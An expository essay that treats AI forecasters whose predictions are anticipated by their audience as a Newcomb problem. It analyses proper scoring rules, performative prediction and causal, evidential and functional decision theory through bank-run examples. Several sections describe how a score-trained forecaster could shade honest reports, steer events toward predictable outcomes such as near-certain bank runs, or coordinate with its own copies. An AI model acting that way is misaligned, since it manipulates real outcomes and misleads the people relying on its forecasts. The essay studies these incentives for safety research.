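# Forecasts that others anticipate: a Newcomb problem for predictive AI

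## Self-fulfilling forecasts and Newcomb's problem

A predictive AI system takes in data and assigns a probability to a future event. Its developers may want it to do only that, and not to push the event towards whatever makes its forecasts look good. Keeping each forecast secret until the event is over does not guarantee this, because people can still react to what they expect the forecast to be, as they might in a bank run.

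Suppose a bank supervisor has an AI system that estimates, at eight each morning, the probability that depositors will run on a certain bank before it closes. The system saves its estimate in a sealed file that nobody opens until the day is over. But a group of large depositors has a copy of the system. The night before, they run the copy on the same data that the original will use, and if it gives a high probability, they go to withdraw their money as soon as the bank opens. Nobody can react to the sealed estimate, but the depositors react to the copy's. The original and the copy run the same *forecasting algorithm* (the fixed weights, code and decoding rule that turn data into a forecast), so the chance of a run still depends on how that algorithm treats the data.

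The *emitted forecast*, written q, is the number in the sealed file. It is also an *erased forecast* because the supervisor hides it until the event has resolved. The *anticipated forecast*, written q-hat, is the number the depositors worked out overnight. The *audience* is the people or systems that act on either number. Whether the AI system has any reason to exploit its influence over the depositors depends on how its developers score it and how it compares the numbers it could report.

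### Scoring a probability

The outcome y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier loss of a forecast q is (q − y)², and lower is better. A forecast of 0.7 has a loss of 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not.

Say the forecaster believes that the event has probability p, and that p stays the same whatever it reports. Its expected loss is then

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²
= q² − 2pq + p
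= (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The term p(1 − p) does not contain q, so the forecaster cannot change it. The term (q − p)² is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the honest report is best. With p = 0.7, the average penalty is 0.21 for an honest report and 0.25 for an exaggerated report of 0.9. Statisticians call a scoring method with this property a *proper scoring rule*.

The proof assumes that p is constant. If the report affects the event's probability, p becomes a function of q, written R(q), and the expected loss becomes (q − R(q))² + R(q)(1 − R(q)). Both terms now depend on q, so the forecaster can lower its loss either by bringing q close to the true probability or by pushing the true probability towards 0 or 1, where events are easier to predict. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of machine learning on data affected by the model's own predictions,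 makes a similar distinction between learning, which fits conditions as they stand, and steering, which shifts them to where errors are smaller.

### Forecasts that change the event

A public forecast can make the event it predicts more or less likely. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the example of a video platform whose model predicts that a visitor will like a clip. The platform displays the clip prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it, so the forecast is self-fulfilling. When a traffic service reports that a road is empty, drivers take that road and fill it, so the forecast is self-defeating. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, attributes the difference to how people respond to what they expect others to do. "Trackers" do what they think others will do, as depositors do in a bank run, while "hermits" do the opposite, as drivers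 do when they avoid a road they expect to be crowded.

A *self-consistent forecast*, or fixed point, is a forecast that is still correct once people have reacted to it. In symbols, it is a number q for which R(q) = q.

Economists argued for decades over whether such forecasts exist. Oskar Morgenstern, who later founded game theory with John von Neumann, denied it in a 1928 book on economic forecasting. According to Friedman's *Fortune Tellers* (2014), Morgenstern held that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure", and he compared the forecaster and the public to Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty, each endlessly trying to guess what the other has guessed. Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, who was working on the effect of published polls on elections, replied in 1954. They distinguished public predictions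 from private ones, which nobody hears and which therefore can't affect the outcome. They then showed that if R is continuous, so that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump, at least one correct public prediction exists. When R(q) is plotted against q inside a square, the curve starts on or above the diagonal at the left edge, because R(0) cannot be less than 0, and ends on or below it at the right edge, because R(1) cannot be more than 1. Since the curve has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and at that point the outcome matches the forecast.

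This refutes the strong form of Morgenstern's claim, that reactions must falsify every forecast people believe, but it helps a working forecaster much less. Palacio-Vera points out that the forecaster must know R to find the crossing point, including how far the audience will believe the announcement, so a correct public forecast may exist without anyone ever finding it. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, extended the question to a model of a whole economy under uncertainty. In that model, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

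Continuity can also fail, for example if all drivers avoid a road when the published chance of a jam is 0.5 or higher and all use it otherwise. Any forecast below 0.5 then produces a jam and any forecast of 0.5 or higher prevents one, so no single forecast is self-consistent. A forecaster that flipped a coin to choose between 0.49 and 0.5 would see jams about half the time, so its average forecast would be nearly right. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) uses this kind of randomisation in a general method for finding a calibrated predictor from repeated trials, without knowing R beforehand or assuming it is continuous. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of trials. Calibrated here means that outcomes match forecasts on average, both overall and across a chosen family of finer tests.

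So the old problem of existence is largely solved, and Perdomo's method partly answers Palacio-Vera's complaint about information, at least for forecasters that get many tries. Two other difficulties remain, and they matter more for an AI system trained on a score.

One difficulty is that there are often several self-consistent forecasts. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks an AI how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that her investors will read the answer. Announcing 0.1 scares them off and makes 0.1 true. Announcing 0.9 makes 0.9 true, and 0.8 is also self-consistent but unstable. All three forecasts are accurate, so the system's choice among them affects the company's prospects, and her question gives no basis for choosing. The expected Brier loss of a self-consistent forecast q is q(1 − q), which is 0.09 at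 both 0.1 and 0.9 and 0.16 at 0.8. A system trained on that score has a reason to avoid 0.8 but no reason to prefer her success to her failure.

The other difficulty is that a self-consistent forecast can score badly. In the bank example, suppose the supervisor publishes her forecast instead of sealing it, and the chance of a run rises linearly from 20% if she publishes 0 to 80% if she publishes 1, so that R(q) = 0.2 + 0.6q. The only self-consistent forecast is 0.5, and its expected Brier loss is 0.25. If she publishes 1 instead, the run happens 80% of the time and the expected loss is 0.04 + 0.16, or 0.20. Publishing 0 also gives 0.20. In general, the expected loss is 0.2 + 0.2q − 0.2q², which is highest at q = 0.5, so the self-consistent forecast has a higher expected loss than any other report. Perdomo constructs a similar example, in which a predictor passes every calibration test in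 a very broad class but explains none of the variation in outcomes and has a loss at least as high as that of any predictor one might compare it with.

### Newcomb's problem

In all of these examples, the published number causes the reaction. The sealed bank forecast causes nothing before closing time, yet a high number in it is correlated with a run on the bank. Newcomb's problem is a standard philosophical puzzle about choices that are correlated with something they do not cause. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and Nozick (1969) first published it in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*.

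A person faces two boxes. The transparent one holds $1,000, and the opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The person may take the opaque box alone or take both. Beforehand, a predictor with an excellent record examined the person and forecast the choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the person would take only that box, and left the box empty if it predicted that the person would take both. By the time the person chooses, nothing can change what the boxes contain.

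| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Person takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Person takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, both for people who take only the opaque box and for people who take both boxes. The opaque box then contains $1,000,000 for 99% of those who take it alone, so they average 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. It is empty for 99% of those who take both boxes, so they average 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. Judging by these averages, one should take only the opaque box.

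The argument for taking both boxes, which decision theorists call a dominance argument, doesn't depend on the predictor's 99% accuracy. Either the million is in the opaque box or it isn't. If it is, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000, while taking only the opaque box yields $1,000,000. If it isn't, taking both yields $1,000, while taking only the opaque box yields nothing. The person is $1,000 better off taking both boxes in either case.

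The two arguments can conflict even when the predictor is far less than 99% accurate. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, notes that the expected-value calculation favours one box whenever the accuracy is above 0.5005. The threshold is so low because the million is a thousand times the sure sum. If it were only ten times as large, the threshold would be 0.55. In general, the threshold is one half plus half the ratio of the sure sum to the uncertain one, so even a weak correlation can outweigh a small certain gain if the uncertain sum is large enough. Nozick thought that at 60% accuracy everybody would take both boxes. Neal doubts it, and points to the many philosophers who discuss the puzzle with a predictor that is right only 90% of the time.

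The calculation needs a correlation that holds for the particular contestant, given everything she knows, and accuracy across the population doesn't guarantee that. Neal discusses a contestant who is a graduate student in philosophy. She knows that the predictor asked her only whether she was one, and that such students nearly always take both boxes. She can therefore work out that the opaque box is empty before she decides, and her choice then gives her no further evidence about what it contains. Both camps agree that she should take both boxes, even if the predictor is right about 99% of contestants.

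Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, maintain that the two arguments are about different games. In the expected-value argument, the predictor can fix how its prediction depends on the choice, while in the dominance argument the person can choose independently of the prediction. Wolpert and Benford prove that these conditions cannot both hold for any predictor better than chance, and they conclude that the puzzle disappears once someone specifies the game. Neal objects that a predictor has no skill if the choice is independent of its prediction, and that this skill defines the problem. Neal has the stronger argument, and I think most defenders of taking two boxes would agree, because their argument never needed statistical independence. It needs only that the choice does not *cause* the contents of the box, and a choice can be excellent evidence for the contents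 without causing them.

### What each decision theory holds fixed

That distinction between causing and indicating separates the main theories of rational choice. Under each theory, the person imagines taking one option, then the other, and compares the outcomes. The theories differ on what may vary between the two imagined cases.

*Causal decision theory* holds fixed everything that the act does not cause. The predictor has already filled the boxes, so the probability m that the million is there is the same whether the agent takes one box or both. Taking one box is then worth $1,000,000 × m and taking both is worth $1,000 more, so the theory recommends taking both, whatever m is.

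*Evidential decision theory* holds fixed only what the person already knows. The probabilities of everything else, including past events, may change given how the person acts. Taking one box is evidence that the opaque box contains the money, so m is 0.99 if the person takes one box and 0.01 if they take both. The theory therefore recommends taking one box.

*Functional decision theory*, a more recent proposal, treats a choice as the output of a procedure that may run in more than one place. An agent using the theory evaluates each option by supposing that the procedure outputs that option everywhere it runs or someone models it accurately, while the rest of the world stays fixed. If the predictor modelled how this person decides, a different decision would come with a different prediction, and the theory recommends taking one box. If the predictor relied on blood pressure, which happened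 to be higher among people who take both boxes, a different decision would leave the blood pressure and the prediction unchanged. Functional decision theory then recommends taking both boxes, as causal theory does, while evidential theory may still recommend taking one.

Philosophers still disagree about the right choice. Nozick reported that nearly everyone finds the answer obvious, but that people split almost evenly and each half thinks the other silly. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, cited in the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0% chose both boxes, 31.2% chose one, and the rest did not commit to either.

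Neal defends causal theory, but his advice depends heavily on how the predictor works. If the predictor relies on statistical patterns, he would take both boxes. He argues that near-perfect accuracy, however, would require the predictor to simulate the person's thoughts, and then the person could not tell whether they were the original or the simulation. Their decision might therefore be what causes the predictor to fill the box, so causal theory itself recommends taking only that box. Depositors who run a copy of the forecaster overnight are predicting it by simulation.

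## How an anticipated forecast becomes a Newcomb problem

In the bank example, the depositors settle their plans overnight, before the forecaster writes anything. That puts the forecaster in the position of the person facing the two boxes.

### Matching the roles

| Newcomb's problem | Sealed bank forecast |
|---|---|
| Person choosing between the boxes | Forecaster |
| Predictor | Depositors with a copy of the forecaster |
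| Predictor's guess about the choice | Anticipated forecast, q-hat |
| Filling the opaque box or leaving it empty | Withdrawing money or leaving it in the bank |
| Money | Score |
| Taking both boxes | Reporting the true chance of a run |
| Taking only the opaque box | Shading the report |

The formula for the Brier loss explains why honesty corresponds to taking both boxes. Write R(q-hat) for the chance of a run when the depositors expect the forecast q-hat. If the forecaster then emits q, its expected loss is

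(q − R(q-hat))² + R(q-hat)(1 − R(q-hat)).

The term R(q-hat)(1 − R(q-hat)) depends only on what the depositors expected, and it is small when a run is nearly certain or nearly impossible. It corresponds to the opaque box in Newcomb's problem because its value is settled by morning, though the forecaster may not know it.

The squared term is the penalty for inaccuracy, and the forecaster can reduce it to zero by reporting the true chance of a run. That saving is like the $1,000 in the transparent box because it is available whatever the depositors did. A forecaster that treats the depositors' behaviour as settled therefore reports honestly. A forecaster that skews its report gives up the sure saving because the skewed report is evidence that the depositors have made the day easy to predict.

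### A worked example

Suppose the chance of a bank run rises linearly with q-hat, the forecast the depositors expect, from 20% if they expect 0 to 60% if they expect 1. Then R(q-hat) = 0.2 + 0.4 × q-hat. The sealed file affects no one, and the copy always gives the same number as the original.

Imagine first that the forecaster can report only 0 or 1/3. Its expected losses are:

| | Depositors expected 0 (chance of a run 0.2) | Depositors expected 1/3 (chance of a run 1/3) |
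|---|---|---|
| Forecaster reports 0 | 0.200 | 0.333 |
| Forecaster reports 1/3 | 0.178 | 0.222 |

A lower loss is better, so 1/3 beats 0 in both columns. This is the dominance argument for taking both boxes. But the copy always agrees with the original, so only two of the four cells can occur. Either both choose 0, with a loss of 0.200, or both choose 1/3, with a loss of 0.222. If we compare only those two cells, 0 is the better report.

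The forecaster can now report any number from 0 to 1. A *causal forecaster* follows causal decision theory, so it takes the depositors' plans as settled. If it starts out believing that they expected a report of 0, it puts the chance of a run at 0.2 and plans to report that. But the depositors' copy would have reached the same plan, so they must have expected 0.2, which makes the chance of a run 0.28. If the forecaster revises its plan to 0.28, the same reasoning gives 0.312, then about 0.325, and so on towards 1/3, where no further revision is needed because 0.2 + 0.4 × 1/3 = 1/3. Any other starting belief leads to the same number, since each round removes 60% of the remaining gap. The causal forecaster therefore reports 1/3, which is self-consistent, and its expected loss is 1/3 × 2/3, or about 0.222.

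An *evidential forecaster* follows evidential decision theory. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) traces the reasoning: the agent's decision is evidence about its decision rule, and so about what a predictor of that rule expected. Here a report of q indicates that the depositors also expected q, so the forecaster puts q in place of q-hat. Its expected loss becomes

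q² − 2q(0.2 + 0.4q) + (0.2 + 0.4q) = 0.2 + 0.2q².

The loss is lowest at q = 0, where it equals 0.200. The evidential forecaster therefore writes 0 in the file, although the chance of a run is 0.2. This adds an inaccuracy penalty of 0.04 but lowers the unpredictable part of the loss from 0.222 to 0.16. The forecaster can't have both the more predictable day and an honest report. If it reported 0.2, the depositors would have expected 0.2 as well, so the chance of a run would be 0.28 and the loss would be 0.208.

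A *functional forecaster* does the same calculation and also reports 0, because the depositors' copy runs its algorithm.

Shading has made the forecast wrong by 20 percentage points. It has also changed the chance of a run, which is 20% with an algorithm that reports 0 and 33% with one that reports 1/3. The supervisor might welcome the lower chance, but shading lowers it only because a rare run is easier to predict in this example. If the chance of a run instead went from 40% to 80% as the anticipated forecast went from 0 to 1, the self-consistent forecast would be 2/3. The evidential forecaster would report 1, and the chance of a run would rise to 80%.

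### When two forecasts are accurate

A shaded forecast can still be accurate. Suppose the depositors all withdraw if the copy gives a number above 0.5, which makes the probability of a run 0.999. Otherwise the probability is 0.10. Forecasts of 0.999 and 0.10 are then both self-consistent.

A report of 0.999 has an expected loss of 0.999 × 0.001, or about 0.001, while a report of 0.10 has an expected loss of 0.09. An evidential or functional forecaster that minimizes expected loss therefore reports 0.999. This choice lowers its expected loss by 0.089, but it makes a run almost certain when the chance could have been one in ten.

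Checking the forecasts against events would not expose this. If the supervisor opened a thousand such files, she would find that a run had followed about 999 of them, as forecast. In the linear example, the same check would quickly reveal the shading, because runs would follow a fifth of the forecasts of 0.

Neither number is better in both cases, so the causal forecaster has no dominance argument for either. Reporting 0.10 to depositors who expected 0.999 has an expected loss of about 0.81, and reporting 0.999 to depositors who expected 0.10 has an expected loss of about 0.90. The forecaster therefore reports its estimate of the chance of a run, and the result depends on its initial beliefs. If it starts with a probability below about 0.44 that the depositors saw a number above 0.5, its estimate of the chance of a run is below 0.5. It concludes that the copy's number was also below 0.5,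 and settles on 0.10. If it starts with a probability above about 0.44, it settles on 0.999 because of that initial belief, not because runs are easy to predict.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives a smoother bank example, in which a newspaper publishes an AI system's forecast and readers decide whether to withdraw. The self-consistent forecasts are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 tie with an expected Brier loss of 0.09, as they did for the startup founder. But under the paper's response curve, a forecast of 1 makes the probability of a run 0.946, so its expected loss is only 0.054. The forecaster with the lowest expected loss would therefore make a run very likely and also overstate its probability. An evidential forecaster would face the same probabilities and losses if readers worked out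 the forecast beforehand.

When a yes-or-no question has several accurate forecasts, the one with the best expected score is always the highest or the lowest. Oesterheld and colleagues prove this for every strictly proper scoring rule, meaning a proper rule under which no other report ties with the honest one.

### How far the best report can be from the truth

Oesterheld and colleagues mostly discuss public forecasts, which cause people to react. But their proofs start from a function that gives the forecaster's beliefs about the outcome for each report it might make, and they don't require the report to cause the outcome. The results therefore also hold for an evidential forecaster whose forecast is sealed, as long as its beliefs about the outcome vary with its report. They hold for a functional forecaster when the audience runs the forecaster's algorithm.

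They do not hold for a causal forecaster with a sealed forecast, because it treats the event as equally likely whatever it reports. If the forecast were public, a causal forecaster would also have a reason to shade it. In an appendix, Oesterheld and colleagues consider an agent in the bank forecaster's position, whose report affects its score and is correlated with the outcome but does not affect the outcome. If the agent uses causal decision theory, it can settle only on a self-consistent forecast. If it uses evidential decision theory, it picks the report with the best score, whether or not that report is accurate.

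For any strictly proper scoring rule and any forecast strictly between 0 and 1, Oesterheld and colleagues construct an audience that makes that forecast the only self-consistent one but lets some other report score better. The proof starts with an audience so suggestible that the event's probability always equals the forecast. Every report is then accurate, and scores differ only because some outcomes are easier to predict. Suppose the chosen forecast is 1/3, and 0.9 scores better with this audience. The proof then makes the audience slightly less suggestible, so that the event's probability is a little closer to 1/3 than the forecast is. Now only 1/3 is accurate, but if the change is small enough, 0.9 is still accurate enough to score better.

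Such cases are not rare. Under mild conditions, a smooth audience response drawn at random has zero probability of making the best report both accurate and strictly between 0 and 1.

For the Brier score, a short calculation gives the size of the error. Let s be the slope of R at the best report, which is how much the chance of the event changes per unit of change in the forecast. Setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero gives

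q − R(q) = s(q − 1/2).

The error is the slope times the report's distance from 1/2. That distance is at most 1/2, so the error is at most half the slope. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a version of this bound for any number of outcomes. They also bound the distance between the best report and the self-consistent forecast. For a yes-or-no question whose slope never exceeds s, with s below 1, that distance is at most s/(2(1 − s)).

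In the linear bank example, the slope is 0.4, so the error can be at most 0.2 and the distance from the self-consistent forecast at most 1/3. A report of 0 reaches both limits. An audience that responded less steeply to the forecast could not make a forecaster with a Brier score less accurate than this. These limits don't measure how much the forecaster changes the event, since with the threshold depositors the error is zero even though the run happens.

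The equation also gives the direction of the error. If a higher anticipated forecast makes the event more likely, as with worried depositors, the best report is more extreme than the true chance. If it makes the event less likely, the best report is closer to one half than the true chance. Suppose drivers avoid a road they expect to be full, and the chance of a jam is 0.9 − 0.4 × q-hat. A causal forecaster reports the self-consistent number, about 0.643. An evidential forecaster reports 0.611, and the true chance is then 0.656. Shading the report improves the expected loss by only 0.002, much less than in the bank example.

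The scoring rule matters too. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster assigned to what happened, which is minus the usual training loss of large language models. Oesterheld and colleagues calculate a limit for this score, which for a yes-or-no question is about 0.22 times the slope, less than half the limit for the Brier score. In the linear bank example, an evidential forecaster with a logarithmic score reports about 0.18, and the true chance of a run is about 0.27. The forecaster does not report 0 because the penalty would be unlimited if a run then happened.

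For yes-or-no questions, a better scoring rule can make the error as small as the designer likes, provided the designer knows the steepest slope the audience's response can have. But as the permitted error shrinks, the penalty for the same mistake becomes enormously larger at some probabilities than at others. Oesterheld and colleagues warn that an AI model trained on their rule might predict much worse near 1/2 than near 2/3, and they prove that every rule this accurate has a similar imbalance. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every audience with a given maximum slope. Even for yes-or-no questions, when several forecasts would be accurate, the rule doesn't make the forecaster indifferent between them, so the forecaster would still have a reason to prefer one future to another.

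To see typical errors as well as the worst ones, Oesterheld and colleagues ran simulations with five possible outcomes and 948 randomly generated audience responses. The distance between the best report and the true distribution averaged 0.10 and exceeded 0.138 in a quarter of the runs. The error was often substantial in these simulations, but because the responses were random, the results don't show how a real group of depositors would behave.

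### Where the forecaster differs from the person at the boxes

The person in Newcomb's problem knows the rules, and Neal counts a case as genuine only if participants believe they know how the game works, including how accurate the predictor is. A forecaster can face the problem with less information, even without any indication that the depositors own a copy of it, as long as it gives runs a higher probability when it reports a higher number on the same data.

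It could learn that without understanding the reason. According to *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, the quantities an evidential agent needs can be estimated by watching similar agents make the same decision and recording their outcomes. For the bank forecaster, these records would probably have to come from other versions of the system, because a fixed algorithm always gives the same number on the same data and so provides no evidence about what would accompany a different number.

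If the forecaster has no such expectation, it reports its honest estimate under either decision theory, but the depositors still react. Suppose it estimates the chance of a run at 0.2 regardless of what anyone expects. It reports 0.2, as the depositors expected, and their reaction makes the true chance 0.28. Its expected loss is 0.208, which is lower than the 0.222 of a causal forecaster with a perfect model of the situation. A low loss is therefore poor evidence that a forecaster has an accurate model of its audience.

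The copy does not have to be perfect either. The standard Newcomb problem has an accuracy threshold, 0.5005, because the person has only two options. If the audience responds smoothly, a forecaster can shade its report by any amount. An error of 0.01 adds only 0.0001 to the Brier loss, while the gain in predictability is roughly proportional to the shift. So even a weak correlation between the emitted and anticipated forecasts makes a little shading worthwhile, unless the self-consistent forecast is exactly one half. The best amount of shading shrinks as the correlation weakens.

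Another difference is that an honest forecaster must consider what the audience expected, because the honest number depends on it, while someone who takes both boxes can ignore what the predictor did. In the linear bank example, the honest number is 0.2 if the depositors expected 0, and 1/3 if they expected 1/3. A causal forecaster always does best to report honestly, but no single number is best in every case. Neal mentions problems related to Newcomb's in which a causal reasoner likewise has to estimate facts it can't see, and its estimates may change as it leans towards one option or another.

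Sometimes the causal forecaster's estimates never settle. Suppose all the drivers avoid a road when they expect a congestion forecast of 0.5 or higher, and use it otherwise. Whenever the causal forecaster plans to report a number on one side of 0.5, it finds that it should report one on the other side. The evidential forecaster's expected loss from reporting q is (1 − q)² below 0.5 and q² from 0.5 upwards. Its best report is therefore exactly 0.5, even though it is certain that the road will be clear.

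The Newcomb structure also requires that the forecaster's report give it evidence about the audience that it doesn't already have. If the morning's data included a message in which the depositors agreed to withdraw, the forecaster would already know how they had reacted to the copy. It would learn nothing more about them from its own report, so even an evidential forecaster would have no reason to shade the forecast and would report the true chance of a run. The philosophy student who can work out that her opaque box is empty is in a similar position.

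Neal also requires that the person care only about the money from a single round, but a forecaster may answer thousands of questions. Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein, two of the researchers behind the work on scoring rules, discuss this in a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. They point out that a system that considers non-causal links might give a worse answer to one question because doing so is evidence that its copies, and its own past and future runs, are also answering in ways that help one another. Training it to care only about the current question would not rule this out, since it could still expect the help from those other answers to outweigh what it loses by answering the current question worse.

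The two problems also differ in what people want from the choice. The person at the boxes wants the money, so the argument is about which choice is rational. The bank supervisor wants an accurate forecast from a system that does not influence the depositors, and she uses the Brier loss only to measure accuracy. She can believe that a rational person would take one box and still want a forecaster that takes both.

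Finally, the comparison assumes that the forecaster chooses among reports by their expected score. Hudson and Treutlein contrast such a forecaster with one that just reports its estimate of each probability. If either 0.8 or 0.3 would be accurate once reported, the forecaster that maximises its score reports 0.8, because the outcome is then easier to predict. The other has no preference between them, so something else must break the tie. With the threshold depositors, the tie-breaker would determine whether a bank run has a one-in-ten chance or is almost certain.

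## The algorithm and its output as separate causes

The sealed forecast and the bank run share a cause, the forecasting algorithm, so a forecaster can gain by shading a number that nobody reads in time. A causal graph has an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Here, the algorithm has one arrow to the sealed forecast it emits and another to the anticipated forecast. The anticipated forecast has an arrow to the depositors' decision about their money, and that decision has an arrow to the run. The emitted forecast has no arrow to the run, only one to the score, which also depends on whether the run happens.

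Someone who reads the sealed number learns something about the algorithm, and so about the copy, the depositors and the run, but secretly replacing the number changes only the score. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, replacing the number with 0 is written do(q = 0). To work out its effects, one sets q to 0, deletes every arrow leading into q and leaves the rest of the graph unchanged.

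Adding a node for the algorithm also helps with the conflict that Wolpert and Benford found between the two arguments in Newcomb's problem. Their graphs have only two nodes, the choice and the prediction. With the third node, one graph can represent both arguments. In that graph, the emitted forecast is a reliable guide to the anticipated one, but replacing the emitted forecast would not affect the anticipated one.

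### Giving the decision rule its own node

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli apply this idea to decision theory in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*. In a mechanised graph, each ordinary variable is paired with a mechanism node, which determines how the variable responds to its causes. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule. In their graph of Newcomb's problem, an arrow leads from the decision rule to the mechanism of the prediction, because a predictor who had studied a different rule would predict differently. No arrow leads from the decision itself to the prediction. For the bank forecaster, the forecast it issues is the decision, and the forecasting algorithm is the decision rule.

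Each decision theory then has its own formula for the expected utility of an option. Write U for utility, D for the decision and "obs" for what the agent has observed:

- evidential: E[U | D = d, obs]
- causal: E[U | do(D = d), obs]
- functional: E[U | do(rule = a)]

The evidential formula leaves every arrow in place. The causal formula cuts the arrow from the rule to the decision, so the decision provides no evidence about the prediction. The functional formula changes the rule, which affects both the decision and the prediction.

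The functional formula also leaves out the observations. MacDermott and his co-authors call this property updatelessness and separate it from functional theory's unusual notion of cause. An agent following an updateless version of causal theory also takes one box in Newcomb's problem, because physically changing its decision rule before the predictor examines it changes the prediction. But the same agent defects against a twin in a prisoner's dilemma, even if the twin runs identical source code, because a physical change to one program doesn't change the other. An agent following functional theory cooperates with the twin because the theory evaluates a change to the shared code's output wherever the code runs, which MacDermott and his co-authors call a logical intervention.

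The depositors' copy is a twin of this kind. If the supervisor installs a different algorithm before the depositors make their copy, the anticipated forecast changes through ordinary physical causation, but if she edits the original at midnight, after they have made it, the copy still gives the old number. By the time the forecaster compares its possible reports at eight in the morning, no physical change to it can affect the anticipated forecast. A functional forecaster that shades its report at that hour is relying on logical dependence.

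### Three probabilities of a run

An example with two simple algorithms separates the quantities that the three theories use. The first algorithm always reports 0 and the second always reports 1/3. The supervisor tosses a coin to decide which to install, and the depositors then copy the installed one. As before, the chance of a run is 0.2 + 0.4 × q-hat, so it is 0.2 with the first and 1/3 with the second.

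Suppose a clerk who does not know how the coin fell replaces the number in the sealed file with either 0 or 1/3. He learns nothing about the coin by doing this, so in both cases he should put the chance of a run at ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 1/3, or about 0.267. If he leaves the file alone and reads it, he learns which algorithm the supervisor installed. The chance is then 0.2 if he reads 0, and 1/3 if he reads 1/3. If the supervisor skips the coin toss and picks an algorithm herself, the chance is 0.2 or 1/3, depending on which one she picks.

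| Chance of a run when someone... | With 0 | With 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| sets the output: P(run \| do(q)) | 0.267 | 0.267 |
| observes the output: P(run \| q) | 0.200 | 0.333 |
| sets the algorithm: P(run \| do(algorithm)) | 0.200 | 0.333 |

A researcher could estimate all three from data. To estimate the effect of the output, she would put random numbers that no depositor could foresee in the files of many banks. To estimate the effect of the algorithm, she would assign algorithms at random before the depositors copied them. To learn what an observed output indicates, she would need only ordinary records of forecasts and bank runs.

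Observing the output and setting the algorithm give the same answers here because the coin affects the run only through the algorithm. They come apart if something else influences both. Suppose the supervisor installs the 1/3 algorithm in tense weeks and the 0 algorithm in calm ones. The two kinds of week are equally common, and tension adds 0.1 to the chance of a run whatever the depositors expect. The probabilities become:

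| Chance of a run when someone... | With 0 | With 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| sets the output | 0.317 | 0.317 |
| observes the output | 0.200 | 0.433 |
| sets the algorithm | 0.250 | 0.383 |

A report of 0 is now evidence of a calm week as well as of calm depositors. Suppose a forecaster uses these figures to choose between the two reports but cannot tell what kind of week it is. An evidential forecaster expects a Brier loss of 0.200 from reporting 0 and 0.256 from reporting 1/3, so it reports 0. A functional forecaster expects a loss of 0.250 from an algorithm that reports 0 and 0.239 from one that reports 1/3, so it reports 1/3. The functional forecaster ignores the part of the correlation that comes from the weeks, because no choice of algorithm would make a tense week calm.

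This example has the structure of the smoking lesion problem, a standard objection to evidential theory. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), which sets out the theory of that name, describes an imaginary world in which smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. Almost everyone with the lesion gets cancer, and almost nobody else does. A simple evidential agent gives up smoking because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion, while causal and functional agents smoke.

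### What a forecaster learns from its own report

Defenders of evidential theory answer the smoking case with the tickle defence, which the philosopher Ellery Eells developed. If the lesion makes people smoke by giving them a craving, a person can notice the craving (the "tickle") before she decides. Smoking then gives her no further evidence that she has the lesion, so evidential theory permits her to smoke.

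A forecaster that can recognise a tense week from its data is in the same position. It learns nothing more about the week from the report it chooses, so an evidential forecaster no longer shades its report for that reason. But the defence also applies to the correlation with the depositors. Yudkowsky and Soares note that an evidential agent that uses this defence takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

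Suppose the forecaster is almost sure that it runs the algorithm that always reports 0. There is a tiny chance that a memory fault will corrupt the saved number after the calculation, and the depositors' copy would not share that fault. Even if the saved number became 1/3, the depositors would still have expected 0 and the chance of a run would still be 0.2. No report would therefore be evidence about what the depositors expect, so a forecaster free to choose would do best to report 0.2. That contradicts its belief that it always reports 0. If it revises the belief and repeats the reasoning, it follows the same steps as the causal forecaster and settles on 1/3.

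Without the memory fault, the evidential calculation can fail altogether. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of problems for agents that are part of the world they reason about, point out that an agent certain of its action gives every alternative a probability of zero. The expected result of an alternative is then 0/0, which is undefined. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that in Newcomb's problem, an evidential agent that starts out certain it will take one box, or certain it will take both, does what it was certain it would do. By the same reasoning, a forecaster certain that it will report 0 cannot compare 0 with any other report.

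Adding a small chance of a fault makes the calculation possible, but Demski and Garrabrant warn that the results may still be unreasonable. In their example, a robot always turns left and would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Because it associates turning right with being broken, it keeps turning left even if the right-hand path is better.

Access to its own weights does not give a forecaster enough self-knowledge for the tickle defence. It could have a complete listing of its code and still not know what number the code will return, because finding out means doing the calculation. Standard probability theory leaves out this gap because it assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of what it knows. In a real system, the evidential incentive to shade probably depends on whether the system compares reports before or after it has effectively reached an answer.

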